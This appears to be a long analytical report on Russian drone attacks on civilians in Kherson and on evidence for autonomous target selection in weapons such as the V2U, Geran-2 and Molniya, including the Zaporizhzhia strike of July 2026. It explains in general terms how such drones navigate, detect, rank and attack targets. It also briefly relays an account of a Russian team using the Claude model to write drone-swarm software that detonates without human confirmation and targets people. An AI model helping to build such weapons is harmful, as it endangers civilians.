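Ukrainian forces retook the southern city of Kherson in November 2022, and Russian forces withdrew across the Dnipro river. From there, their drones can reach the streets on the other bank. Attacks on civilians grew sharply in the summer of 2024. UN human rights monitors investigated them in *Deadly Drones* (2025), Human Rights Watch in *Hunted From Above* (2025), and the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, appointed under the UN Human Rights Council, in *They are hunting us* (2025).

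| Investigation | Scope | Interviews | Videos | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deadly Drones* | Short-range drones across Ukraine, February 2022 to April 2025 | Survivors, witnesses, medical staff and officials | More than 100 located on the map, all from Russian drones in Kherson region | Some attacks appear deliberate; the pattern fits a policy of attacking anyone in certain areas |
| Human Rights Watch | Quadcopters in two parts of Kherson, June to December 2024 | 59 people, 36 of them survivors or witnesses | 83 from Russian military-affiliated channels | At least 45 apparently deliberate attacks; apparent crimes against humanity |
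| Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine | Kherson city and 16 other places, from July 2024 | 91 people | More than 300 examined, 124 located | Deliberate attacks under an organisational policy; murder as a crime against humanity |

Individual cases show how much the operators could see. On 28 September 2024, a drone followed Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old on a bicycle, for nearly 300 metres and dropped a munition beside her. Human Rights Watch matched her account to the drone's footage, in which she swerves along the road for at least 13 seconds before the explosion. Ten days later, a 68-year-old man got out of his car because a drone was following it. He told the UN monitors that he pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show he was unarmed, and that the operator then dropped a munition on him. In Kharkiv region, a drone wounded a couple in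 their sixties who were gathering hay, then dropped a second munition on them as they lay on the ground.

Posts on the messaging service Telegram are the best evidence that such attacks followed a plan. Channels that supported or claimed to belong to Russian units published maps with "red zones" and announced that any vehicle moving there was a target. The three bodies differ on how closely these channels reflect official orders. Neither the UN monitors nor Human Rights Watch could verify who ran them, and the UN monitors also could not verify whether they expressed official policy. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, however, linked the channels to the units that carried out the attacks. It inferred an organisational policy partly from their posts and partly from the scale of the attacks, which had continued for more than ten months along over 100 km of riverbank.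 By its next report the affected stretch was more than 300 km long, according to Ukrinform's *Russian drone strikes on civilians near frontline amount to crimes against humanity*.

The three bodies drew on similar Russian footage, so their agreement about the videos does not count as three separate confirmations. Their interviews are stronger evidence, especially where the Commission identified people in the videos and then spoke to them. The videos cannot show what share of Russian drone attacks hit civilians, because the channels chose what to publish. Human Rights Watch also did not study attacks on military targets. The operators chose their targets on live video and could have stopped the attacks. None of the three bodies is a court, but together they have much better evidence of who chose the targets than exists for any of the Lancet or KUB attacks.

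The casualty figures cover more than these deliberate attacks. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120 per cent rise in casualties from 2024, when they killed 226 and injured 1,528. The totals include people hurt in lawful attacks on soldiers nearby, and victims in Russian-occupied territory, such as a woman killed in Horlivka in December 2025. Russian attacks probably caused most of these casualties, but not all. *Deadly Drones* attributes 89 per cent of civilian casualties from short-range drones up to April 2025 to Russian attacks on government-held territory.

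The monitors' 2025 figures cover every kind of short-range drone and do not separate those with AI from those that a pilot steered by hand. They therefore can't support the argument Mako bases on them, that AI-assisted drones have made civilians less safe. Civilian casualties from all weapons rose by another 37 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, but UN News (2026) attributes this largely to long-range missiles and drones.

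Human Rights Watch sent the Russian government a summary of the findings on 14 April 2025 and followed up in May, but received no answer. Russia does not recognise the Commission and did not respond to its questions. Russian officials have instead accused Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in the occupied part of Kherson Province. The Commission could not corroborate these accusations without Russian cooperation.

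The accusation against Ukraine has some basis. UN monitors verified that short-range drones had killed 61 civilians and injured 282 in occupied territory up to April 2025, and in the cases they reviewed, they found no sign that the cars and buses had a military use. Ukraine should also account for these attacks, but they don't explain what Russian operators did in Kherson.

### Does an operator protect anyone?

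In June 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that the problem was a warring party that wilfully broke the law, not the drones themselves. The evidence from Kherson supports this. The operator who followed Pavlenko had the information, time and power to make a real decision, which is what supporters of "meaningful human control" ask for. Mako concludes that such abuses show the need for standards of meaningful human control, but these operators would probably have met them. Supporters could fairly answer that the law already forbids attacks on civilians, and that their standard is meant to address machines that nobody supervises instead.

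An operator's control can protect civilians. An operator who wants to obey the law needs a clear picture and a working link, and some must have turned away from a target after a second look. Nobody knows how many, because the people who run the channels have no reason to show an attack that a pilot called off. Control also leaves evidence. The cameras that operators used to chase cyclists recorded what the operators could see, and investigators used the footage to establish intent. For this reason, Human Rights Watch wants drone units to keep flight logs and open them to oversight bodies.

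### Errors and deliberate attacks

Russia argues at the UN that autonomy in weapons can reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes and by their mental and physical state. The argument has some merit when an operator means to attack a soldier but hits a civilian by mistake, perhaps because he is exhausted or frightened, or has only seconds to study a small image.

Some of the harm in Ukraine may come from operators mistaking civilians for soldiers. About two-thirds of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones were men, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in Kherson region. The UN monitors suggest that operators may have assumed that men were soldiers. Troops on both sides have also used unmarked civilian cars, which makes mistakes more likely. Software might classify shapes more consistently than a tired pilot, but it could not identify a driver through a car roof.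 When a person's status is in doubt, the law already requires attackers to presume that the person is a civilian.

If an operator recognises a cyclist as a civilian and attacks her anyway, more sleep or a better camera would not prevent the attack and would only improve his aim. A defender of the Kherson operators could claim that they had misidentified their victims, and the caption on Pavlenko's video did call her a Ukrainian soldier. That excuse is much less plausible for the attack on a man with his hands in the air, or for the attacks on ambulances and first responders (UN monitors counted at least 29). Misidentification cannot explain the posts that declared every vehicle a target in advance.

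Autonomy could make such a policy easier to carry out. A commander could set the target type to "vehicle" and the search area to the red zone, and the software would attack without tiring. These settings would limit the target type and area, as Russia's list suggests, but the attack they specified would be a crime. In a red zone, an operator's moral attitudes, which Russia's papers treat as a source of harm, may be a civilian's only protection. A weapon that could attack only tanks would spare cyclists, but a commander who wanted to attack cyclists would use a different drone.

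Orders, discipline and prosecution are the remedies for deliberate attacks. Russian criminal law punishes breaches of humanitarian law, as Mako notes, and Belousov told the academy graduates that officers must enforce strict discipline. But in mid-2025, Human Rights Watch knew of no effort by the Russian government to investigate the Kherson attacks credibly or stop them.

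## Drones and missiles built to find targets without an operator, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, Ukrainian officials have reported several Russian drones and one missile that may find their own targets. For most of them, the published evidence is only that the weapon carries a camera and a computer, plus someone's interpretation of what these do. When a weapon finds its own target, nobody decides to hit that particular person or vehicle, so orders and prosecutions are harder to apply than they are to an operator who sees the person he is about to kill.

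### How a weapon can search alone

If planners send a drone with no link to an operator to look for howitzers in a strip of countryside behind the front, it has to go through five steps to find and attack one.

| Step | What the weapon does | What people fix before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to the area | Follows a route, using satellites or an estimate based on its own speed and turns | Route and search area |
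| Correct its position | Compares camera images or ground heights with a stored map | The map |
| Detect objects | Marks objects in each image and gives each a class and a confidence score | The classes, and the pictures that train the software |
| Rank them | Discards low scores and puts the rest in order | The minimum score and the order of priority |
| Attack | Locks on to the first object on the list and dives | Whether it may attack without confirmation |

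The first two steps are navigation and the third is target recognition. After that, an operator with a working link could still choose the target. Selection becomes autonomous only if the weapon goes from ranking targets to attacking one without a person's confirmation.

The people who prepare such a flight decide almost everything except which particular object the drone will attack. They can rank howitzers above trucks as targets, but they don't know whether a howitzer will be in the area that day or who will be standing beside it. Navigation errors can also shift the search area. If the drone's estimate of its position is off by 3 km, it may search a village that the planners meant to exclude.

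### What a computer in the wreckage can prove

Many claims about these weapons are based on their reported use of Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the modules are consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, and that Nvidia does not design them for military use or sell them in Russia.

The computer can handle all five steps or only one. It may match the ground below with a stored map, process video for a pilot, or keep a lock on a target. The Lancet carries a computer from the same family, and GUR says an operator guides the drone. Calibre Defence, a British trade publication, writes that a camera and a Jetson can be used for navigation, and could also detect targets if the developers have trained the software well.

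However, a Jetson has more computing power than image navigation or target lock needs, which makes recognition software somewhat more likely. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, points out in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026) that image navigation needs very little computing, and that Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile matches pictures of the ground with an Intel processor of a 1980s design. A cheap computer the size of a credit card is now enough for both navigation and target lock. But engineers often install more computing power than they need at first, so that they can add functions later.

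Recovered software could show which classes of object the weapon searches for and whether the program waits for a person to confirm. Investigators have reportedly read such code in the wreck of a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). Flight logs could show more, including which objects the software detected on a particular flight and whether the weapon received any command.

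If a drone with no receiver followed and hit a truck that had driven into the area after launch, then barring a lucky accident, its software must have selected the truck, because nobody could have entered the truck's position beforehand or marked it on a screen. A hit on a fuel tank would not show that the software selected the target, because a planner could have entered the tank's coordinates before launch.

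### The V2U

The evidence for autonomous target selection is stronger for the V2U than for the other weapons discussed here. The V2U is a propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kg. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), GUR first noticed it at a military display in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. It was unclear which company had developed it.

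GUR published its findings on 9 June 2025. It said the drone's key feature was its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone's entry on the War & Sanctions portal, where GUR publishes the components of Russian weapons, was worded more cautiously. It listed detection and recognition of objects, with "automatic targeting possible" (reported in Vincent, 2025, *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony & Intel components*).

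The specialists who took the V2U apart found a Jetson Orin, a good camera, a 128-gigabyte drive and a laser rangefinder pointing at the ground. They also found a mobile network router with a Ukrainian SIM card. United24 Media reports that operators could use this connection to take manual control and fly the drone like an FPV drone. GUR announced that the drone chose its own targets, but a person could also have chosen them over this connection.

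GUR used these parts to infer how the V2U navigates. It found only one satellite navigation module, which "likely" meant that Russia had stopped relying on satellites because of jamming, according to a GUR statement quoted in NV's *AI-driven drone used by Russia in Sumy poses new threat* (2025). The drone could instead compare camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Analysts from RUSI, a London defence think tank, said in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* (2025) that a drone flying low and level could also use the rangefinder to measure how the ground rises and falls, then look for the same profile on its map. According to the article, the V2U searches for objects that match stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. If so, those images are the main limit on the types of target it looks for.

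The strongest evidence comes from V2Us recovered in October and November 2025. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that these had no modem or other means of outside communication, while those intercepted in June and July had modems for the mobile network. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous weapon.

The reported lack of a modem in the later V2U drones is a good reason to think that nobody could confirm or cancel their attacks. It is weaker evidence about who chose the target, because a V2U without a modem could still fly to coordinates set before launch. CSIS relied on Ukrainian technical analysis, so its account does not independently confirm what was in the wrecks, and it doesn't say how many drones the specialists examined.

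CSIS also says that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available program that finds objects in images. That would be evidence about the drone's software as well as its hardware. The description is slightly inconsistent, though, because CSIS also says the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by class, and YOLOv5 normally assigns every object a class. CSIS mentions recovered software elsewhere, so Ukrainian specialists may have better proof than they have published.

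### Flying in groups

The claim that V2Us search for and attack targets in groups comes mainly from Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist who also examined the Lancet flights to Kyiv. In May 2025 he reported that seven of them had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in Kharkiv region. By his account, the drones detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle, and then dived. He thought colours painted on their wings helped them identify one another. Long War Journal notes that GUR did not address group flight.

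CSIS appears to describe the same attack, and says the drones "deviated from a preplanned mission", but it cites no flight log or Russian order showing what the mission was. The planners may have chosen the depot themselves, perhaps believing that Ukrainian troops used it. An operator could also have directed at least some of the seven drones, since the attack took place in May and V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July still had modems.

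Seven drones circling together suggest software that coordinates their flight, since seven pilots would find this difficult by hand. Such software is different from software that selects targets. CSIS calls the explanation of the wing colours "inferential". The drones could also have communicated by radio, as the V2U's parts included a Wi-Fi adapter.

If the V2Us did choose these targets, the software may have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones. Or, as Long War Journal suggests, its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers on both sides use them. Better software would correct the first problem, but in the second case it would only find more civilian vehicles.

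### Geran-2 drones with onboard computers

The Geran-2 is the Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone that normally flies to coordinates planners enter before launch. In June 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down one from a new MS series in Sumy region. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that GUR found an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin computer inside. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) identifies the computer as a developer kit, a version made for trying out software. According to UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136 with a camera*, the drone also carried an improved Iranian satellite navigation system.

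The Ukrainian technology site Mezha said the computer could compare the camera's picture with stored models to aim automatically or select a target. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov went much further, calling the MS001 a platform that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands" in OODA Loop's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. But TechSpot, which also relays his claims, lists a radio modem among the drone's remains.

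A Russian account suggests that an operator may have used that modem. www1.ru's *NVIDIA Module Found in Geran-2* (2025) says the new version can strike targets up to 150 km away, recognizing them in flight, and that an operator can also fly it like an FPV drone. A Geran-2 can travel well over 1,000 km, and distance doesn't limit its recognition software. But 150 km is about as far as a radio signal can reach a drone 1.5 km up, so the figure looks like the limit of an operator's link. The MS series may therefore have been a remotely piloted Geran with software to help the pilot, at least within that range.

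Later claims concern other versions of the Geran. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* relays Beskrestnov's report of a "Geran Seeker" with automatic target recognition and guidance, which is apparently widely used in Zaporizhzhia region. The Ukrainian news site Glavred says it was built to find and hit priority targets. In Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko of the Ukrainian Air Force says that the jet-powered Geran-4 has machine vision that can identify and follow targets. He also says it is hard to judge how much AI Russia uses.

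The article's example is a jet drone that hit a locomotive in Odesa region in late September 2026 and killed two railway workers. The drone could have selected the locomotive autonomously, because a locomotive moves. An operator watching relayed video could equally have selected it, as Beskrestnov thought had happened in that month's attack on the security service's headquarters. UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* relays another of his claims, that a drone launched from Crimea found a specific target in a Ukrainian port by itself. Port equipment mostly stays in one place, so a planner may well have chosen the target before the launch.

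### Geran-2 drones that home on radar

A passive radar seeker detects a radar's signal and steers the weapon towards its source. It doesn't need a camera or AI. GUR said in August 2026 that Russia had begun installing these seekers on Geran-2s to attack Ukrainian air-defence systems and radar stations.

These drones get less attention than the ones with Nvidia computers, but they may be better examples of autonomous target selection. If planners send one to an area and it dives at whichever radar it detects first, no person has chosen that radar. If they already know where a radar is and send the drone there, the seeker only corrects the last part of the flight. GUR did not say which method Russia uses.

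The seeker limits the type of target quite well, since a cyclist or a bus emits no radar signal. But airports, ships and weather services use radar, so their safety depends on how well the receiver tells signals apart. Radar operators can also switch their radar off, which protects them but may make the drone miss or, if it keeps searching, find another emitter.

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, could already find and attack radars in the 1990s. So a Geran-2 that searches for radars would be a good example of the existing, highly automated weapons that Russia wanted to keep out of the definition of LAWS.

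### The S-71 Monochrome missile

The S-71 Monochrome is a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2026), published on 12 August 2026, reports that GUR found a Jetson Orin module in one and says this "may indicate" the use of AI.

The announcement does not mention any recovered software or say what the computer did. Navigation is a likely use, because a cruise missile flies far into territory where Ukraine jams satellite signals. The computer could also have helped the missile recognise a building that planners had chosen and hit the right part of it. It could have selected targets autonomously, but GUR does not claim that it did. As with the Lancet, GUR's caution is credible, because a bolder claim would have better supported its case for sanctions.

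### The Molfar study of developers and patents

Molfar prepared its study in November 2026, with help from the Ukrainian technology site AIN, to trace the people behind these systems. The study's broadest claim is that Russia is deliberately moving towards weapons that detect, classify and strike targets with no human involvement.

The study's claims about navigation and target lock are well supported. *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025), an investigation by the Russian-language science outlet T-invariant, reported in March 2025 that Russian forces used AI to guide attack drones by optical navigation. Beskrestnov says Russian drones now map Ukrainian terrain almost daily for this purpose, and he expects cheap missiles to use the maps on a large scale in 2027 (Levycká 2026, *Rusko hledá způsob, jak obejít ukrajinské systémy elektronického boje a nové technologie*). The Lancet footage and ZALA's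 own statements support the claim about target lock.

Molfar also says that Russia uses a navigation module called Susanin, or systems based on it, in the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya. Other evidence supports this only weakly. GUR has listed a Chinese camera from a Geran-4, and Cherevashenko says the drone has machine vision, but neither names the module.

The claims about individuals are better evidence of what they intended than of what they achieved. In 2022 Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, spoke publicly about cameras for drones and navigation without GPS. His name later appeared on patents for recognising military equipment, searching for objects by image and guiding aircraft. In 2023 Alexei Florov, a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros, told the Defence Ministry about talks with the team of the AI developer Stanislav Ashmanov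 on a guidance system for FPV drones. A patent records what the applicants say they invented, and talks may lead to nothing. An investigator would need a contract, or matching code from a wreck, to link the patents or the talks to the V2U.

The study's evidence of autonomous target selection comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which it says has reported drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets. GUR did say this about the V2U. It made a much weaker claim about the Monochrome, so the study's statement about cruise missiles goes beyond that announcement.

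Other evidence shows that some Russian developers want to remove the operator. OBOZ.UA's *Россия использовала Claude для создания дронов-камикадзе с автовыбором целей* relays a press account of a report by the American AI company Anthropic. The account describes a small Russian team that used the company's Claude model from May 2026 to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The software was meant to order detonation without human confirmation, and its list of targets included people. The developers claimed to have state funding, including from the Defence Ministry, but Anthropic could not confirm this. The account does not connect the software to any weapon in service.

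Molfar is probably right that the last step is technically small, because a developer whose software already marks and ranks vehicles only has to remove the wait for an operator's approval. But this does not show that the Russian military has decided to take that step across its weapons.

### How many there are and how well they work

Nobody has published a reliable count of Russia's V2U launches. In mid-May 2025, Beskrestnov said that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. This is one expert's estimate, which the Institute for the Study of War and Long War Journal both repeat. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner said in Online.UA's *Western components of 2025 production contain Shaheds shot down over Ukraine* that Russia also used V2Us against Kharkiv, but did not give a number.

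The public evidence on the MS series comes mostly from the one drone shot down in Sumy region, and GUR has not said how many Monochromes carry the computer. These few examples are part of a much larger drone campaign. LB.ua's *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026) counts 10,946 propeller-driven drones, including decoys, and 9,458 jet drones in Ukrainian airspace during the autumn of 2026. There is no public estimate of how many of these 20,404 drones had recognition software.

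There is even less evidence on performance. The same article says that Ukraine shot down about 80 per cent of the ordinary drones and 60 to 70 per cent of the jet-powered ones. The difference probably has more to do with speed than software. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) that Russia already uses Gerans with AI against Kyiv. He adds that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors. In July 2026 Beskrestnov said that both sides were at an early stage of testing autonomous target selection in combat. He also believes that Russia has used the V2U to train its software. The early modems could have sent back pictures for training, and CSIS describes a reconnaissance version that lands by parachute.

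Even fairly accurate software can produce many wrong targets where military vehicles are rare. Suppose a drone sees 100 vehicles, of which five are military. Its software marks 80 per cent of the military vehicles as targets, but also 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It will mark four military vehicles and about five civilian ones, so a drone that attacked any marked vehicle would hit a civilian one more than half the time. This mistake is much less likely on a road that only soldiers use.

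Molfar argues that large numbers of cheap drones would make up for an error rate as high as 25 per cent, a hypothetical figure, but does not say which errors it means. The argument is reasonable for a commander who wants to destroy vehicles, but using more drones increases the danger to people near the search area. At that error rate, four drones would make one mistake and 100 would make 25.

### The four questions for the V2U

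An operator could have chosen the target for V2Us with a modem. For those without one, either a planner entered a location or the software selected an object, and GUR and CSIS favour the second explanation. If the software selected the object, people chose only the kind of target and where to look for it.

An operator could stop the early V2Us when they were within reach of the mobile network, but according to CSIS, nobody could stop the later ones. This is hard to reconcile with Russia's position that a weapon's control system should provide for intervention by an operator or an "upper-level control system". Russia repeated that position in a paper to the UN in 2025, the year it seems to have removed the V2U's modem. The paper covers weapons with AI in general, so it would apply to the V2U even if Russia called the drone ordnance. The other drones in a group could hardly count as the upper-level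 system, because even if they recognise each other's wings, no one has shown that one can call off another's attack.

Russia can make a stronger case by pointing to limits set before launch, which its papers list among the means of control. A search area entered by a planner would count, but there is no public evidence that the V2U has one. Its 60 km range limits the area only very loosely, to a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres. Its flight time, up to an hour according to the War & Sanctions portal, limits how long it can operate, whether or not anyone chose that limit. Stored images of tanks and artillery would limit the type of target. Russia sets no standard for how reliably the software must apply such a limit, so on its terms the images could count as control even if the drone sometimes mistook a delivery van for a military truck.

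The officer who ordered the attack on Velykyi Burluk is not publicly known. Under Russia's papers, developers and manufacturers are also responsible for their own decisions, but it is not clear which company developed or manufactured the V2U.

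## The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine near the front line, and killed three people. Ukrainian officials say the drone had no link to an operator and its software made the final choice of target, as may have happened with some V2Us. They consider this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with experimental autonomous targeting killed civilians. *The New York Times* published their findings on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the fullest summary. Most other accounts repeat the *Times* report, so they do not independently confirm it.

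### The Molniya drone

The Molniya ("lightning") is a fixed-wing attack drone made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. According to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ* (2026), it carries up to 5 kg of explosive and flies 30 to 60 km, depending on the version. An operator normally steers it by radio. ISW reports that Russian forces have also used Molniyas since at least August 2025 to carry FPV drones closer to their targets.

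Estimates of how many of these drones Russia uses differ widely. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) gives a maximum of 10 a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector. The radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov says Ukraine shoots down 30,000 a month, or about 1,000 a day. If both figures were right, Zaporizhzhia would account for about 1 per cent of the total, which is implausibly low for a sector where Russia tries out new drones, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

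On 1 July, Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya without a control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian facility. It carried only a camera and a computer, a combination he had previously seen only on the V2U, according to Digi24. He said then that navigation, target identification and attack *would become* fully autonomous. But two days later, without saying what he had learned in between, he called it the autonomous version and said Russia was using it in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*).

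The day after the strike, he said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that these Molniyas had no satellite navigation either and usually ran YOLOv5, the object-detection program that CSIS also mentions for the V2U. He was describing this type of drone, not the wreck from the petrol station.

### The attack on the petrol station

Russia was attacking petrol stations across Ukraine at the time. TSN's *РФ вгатила по заправці у Запоріжжі* (2026) cites Le Monde's count of more than 150 stations targeted in two months. TSN's *Окупанти від ранку гатять по АЗС* (2026) describes the campaign as a response to Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries and on trucks taking fuel to Crimea and other occupied territory.

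UNN reported that on the morning of 6 July Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, said Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia since early that day and that one strike had injured three people. Late that afternoon, KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) cited the emergency service as saying that one woman had been killed and ten people injured. Fedorov later said that two people had been killed and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

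The final death toll was three. Tetiana Bubynets, 19, was a second-year accounting student who also had a job, according to OBOZ.UA. The others were Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The reports differ on the time of day. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* puts the strike in the afternoon, while Головне в Україні's *До двох зросла кількість загиблих* (2026) quotes Fedorov as calling it a morning attack. The discrepancy matters because Russian drones attacked several stations that day, and investigators had to match a particular wreck to a particular explosion. The published accounts don't explain how they did it.

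The accounts also differ on where the drone hit. Fedorov said it struck the grounds of the station and damaged cars there. In the later accounts, it hit a building or a wall before reaching its target. Both could be true if the building or wall stood at the edge of the station.

### What investigators saw and what they inferred

Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage. They showed the newspaper's reporters two wrecked drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia computer in each. The table separates what these people report seeing from the conclusions that they or others drew.

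| Observation | Who reports it | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| A Jetson Orin computer in each of two wrecks | Reporters, with photographs; Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures | The computer made the targeting decisions |
| A camera but no antenna | Ukrainian investigators | No operator could steer the drone or call it off |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Ukrainian officials and experts | None of the six had an operator |
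| Pictures of terrain in an unencrypted computer | Ukrainian experts | The drone used them to stay on course |
| Code showing which kinds of object the software could recognise and attack | Ukrainian experts | The drone was making for propane tanks that it had picked itself |

Only the first observation has support from outside Ukraine. The reporters could see that the computers existed but had to rely on Ukrainian experts to explain the code. None of the accounts says that anyone has published the code or a flight log.

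It is also unclear whether the experts read the code in the drone that killed the three people. Meduza says the unencrypted computer was in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which could mean any of several drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says experts found the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. But Czech public television's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* (ČT24) says the fatal drone survived in unexpectedly good condition. Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's report.

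The Insider's version seems more likely. Some of the AI-equipped drones had failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so investigators were more likely to find a readable computer in one of those than in a drone whose warhead had exploded. If that version is right, the code shows what that type of drone could do, and investigators inferred that the fatal drone could do the same. Головне в Україні's *NYT* attributes to Ukrainian air defence the statement that the 6 July drone had this system, which is consistent with an identification based partly on how the drone flew.

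The code is stronger evidence of target recognition than anything published about the Geran-2 or the Monochrome missile. According to ČT24, Russian developers had trained the software on civilian objects, including fuel tanks and petrol stations. The missing antenna suggests that the software did more than mark targets, because the drone couldn't receive an operator's approval.

### How much was left to the software?

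According to The Insider, operators directed the drone towards a specific petrol station, and the software selected a target only in the last part of the flight. Meduza describes the same division of work.

If this is right, the common headline that the drone chose its own target is only partly true, because people had already chosen the station, and with it the customers and staff who might be there. The software chose between objects a few dozen metres apart. If the station had only one propane tank, the software had little to choose between and did much the same job as a missile's camera that finds the right part of a building.

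If no person picked out the tank, the drone still selected its target autonomously, but from a far narrower range than if it had searched a district for any vehicle. The choice of the station, rather than the tank, put the victims in danger, and according to the Ukrainian account, people made that choice.

The drone probably never reached its target. The Insider says it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station and exploded there. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says it crashed into a wall. Nobody could have seen from outside that it was aiming at the propane tanks, so investigators must have inferred this from its direction and the list of objects in the code.

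### Other explanations

It is unlikely that a pilot steered the fatal drone live and misjudged the gap beside the building, provided the drone was built like the ones investigators examined. Live steering would have required a receiver for commands and some way to send back video. Radio silence alone would not rule this out, because OBOZ.UA reported in its story on the autonomous Molniyas that some Molniyas transmit video on frequencies that most Ukrainian monitoring equipment struggles to detect. The missing antenna is better evidence against live steering. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable would need no antenna, and Euromaidan Press reported three days after the strike that Russia was testing a fibre-optic Molniya. But such a drone carries a spool of cable, and no account mentions one.

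However, ČT24 reports that similar drones found later had apparently also worked with a human commander. It doesn't explain the remark, which may refer only to whoever planned the flight.

An operator's target lock would also have needed a link, at least until the operator had marked the tank on a screen, so the missing antenna is evidence against that too. A planner could, however, have loaded a picture of one particular tank before launch, and the software would then have searched for an object that a person had chosen. A list of several kinds of target suggests a more general search, but developers may install the same list on every drone and let planners narrow it for each flight. Only the settings for this flight would show which kind of search the software ran.

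The software may instead have misidentified part of the building as a tank and steered the drone into the wall. A log would then show a detection at that spot. Nothing published rules this out. It would still be a case of autonomous target selection, but one in which the software selected the wrong target.

A malfunction is just as hard to rule out. The drone could have drifted off course, lost power or suffered damage, and hit the wall before its software had marked anything. In that case, its last recorded images would show no detection, and the drone, though flying without an operator, would have killed three people without selecting a target.

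Alternatively, the drone may have been flying to a point on its map without using its recognition software. A crash a few metres short would look the same in either case.

The evidence makes it likely that nobody was steering the drone, and fairly likely that this type of drone could pick out a propane tank by itself. It does not show that this drone had done so before it hit the wall. According to ČT24, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said only that the strike "would be" the first documented case if the drone had used autonomous AI. In October, LB.ua dropped that condition and introduced an interview by stating that analysis of the wreckage had shown that the drone chose its own target.

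If the Ukrainian account is right, the strike was the first known case of a Russian drone killing civilians autonomously, but it may not have been the first time an autonomous drone killed people. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that two years earlier it sent ten autonomous quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy whatever they met, and that they killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut. Ukraine is also testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

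Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports any Russian comment on the strike or on the software.

### What the responsible official had to know

Under Russia's responsibility rule, the official who assigned the mission is responsible for the deaths, whichever explanation of the crash is right. This holds even if the software failed, because he sent the drone to a petrol station in a city.

He would first have had to know whether the station was a lawful target. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, it was a lawful target only if it made an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offered a definite military advantage. Russia could argue that Ukrainian troops used petrol stations. A TSN report gives this some support: the commander of Ukraine's 422nd drone regiment had banned his soldiers from meeting at stations near the front line. But the ban does not show whether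 troops used this station on 6 July. If Russia attacked it only in response to strikes on refineries, the attack was unlawful under the same article, which bans reprisals against civilian objects.

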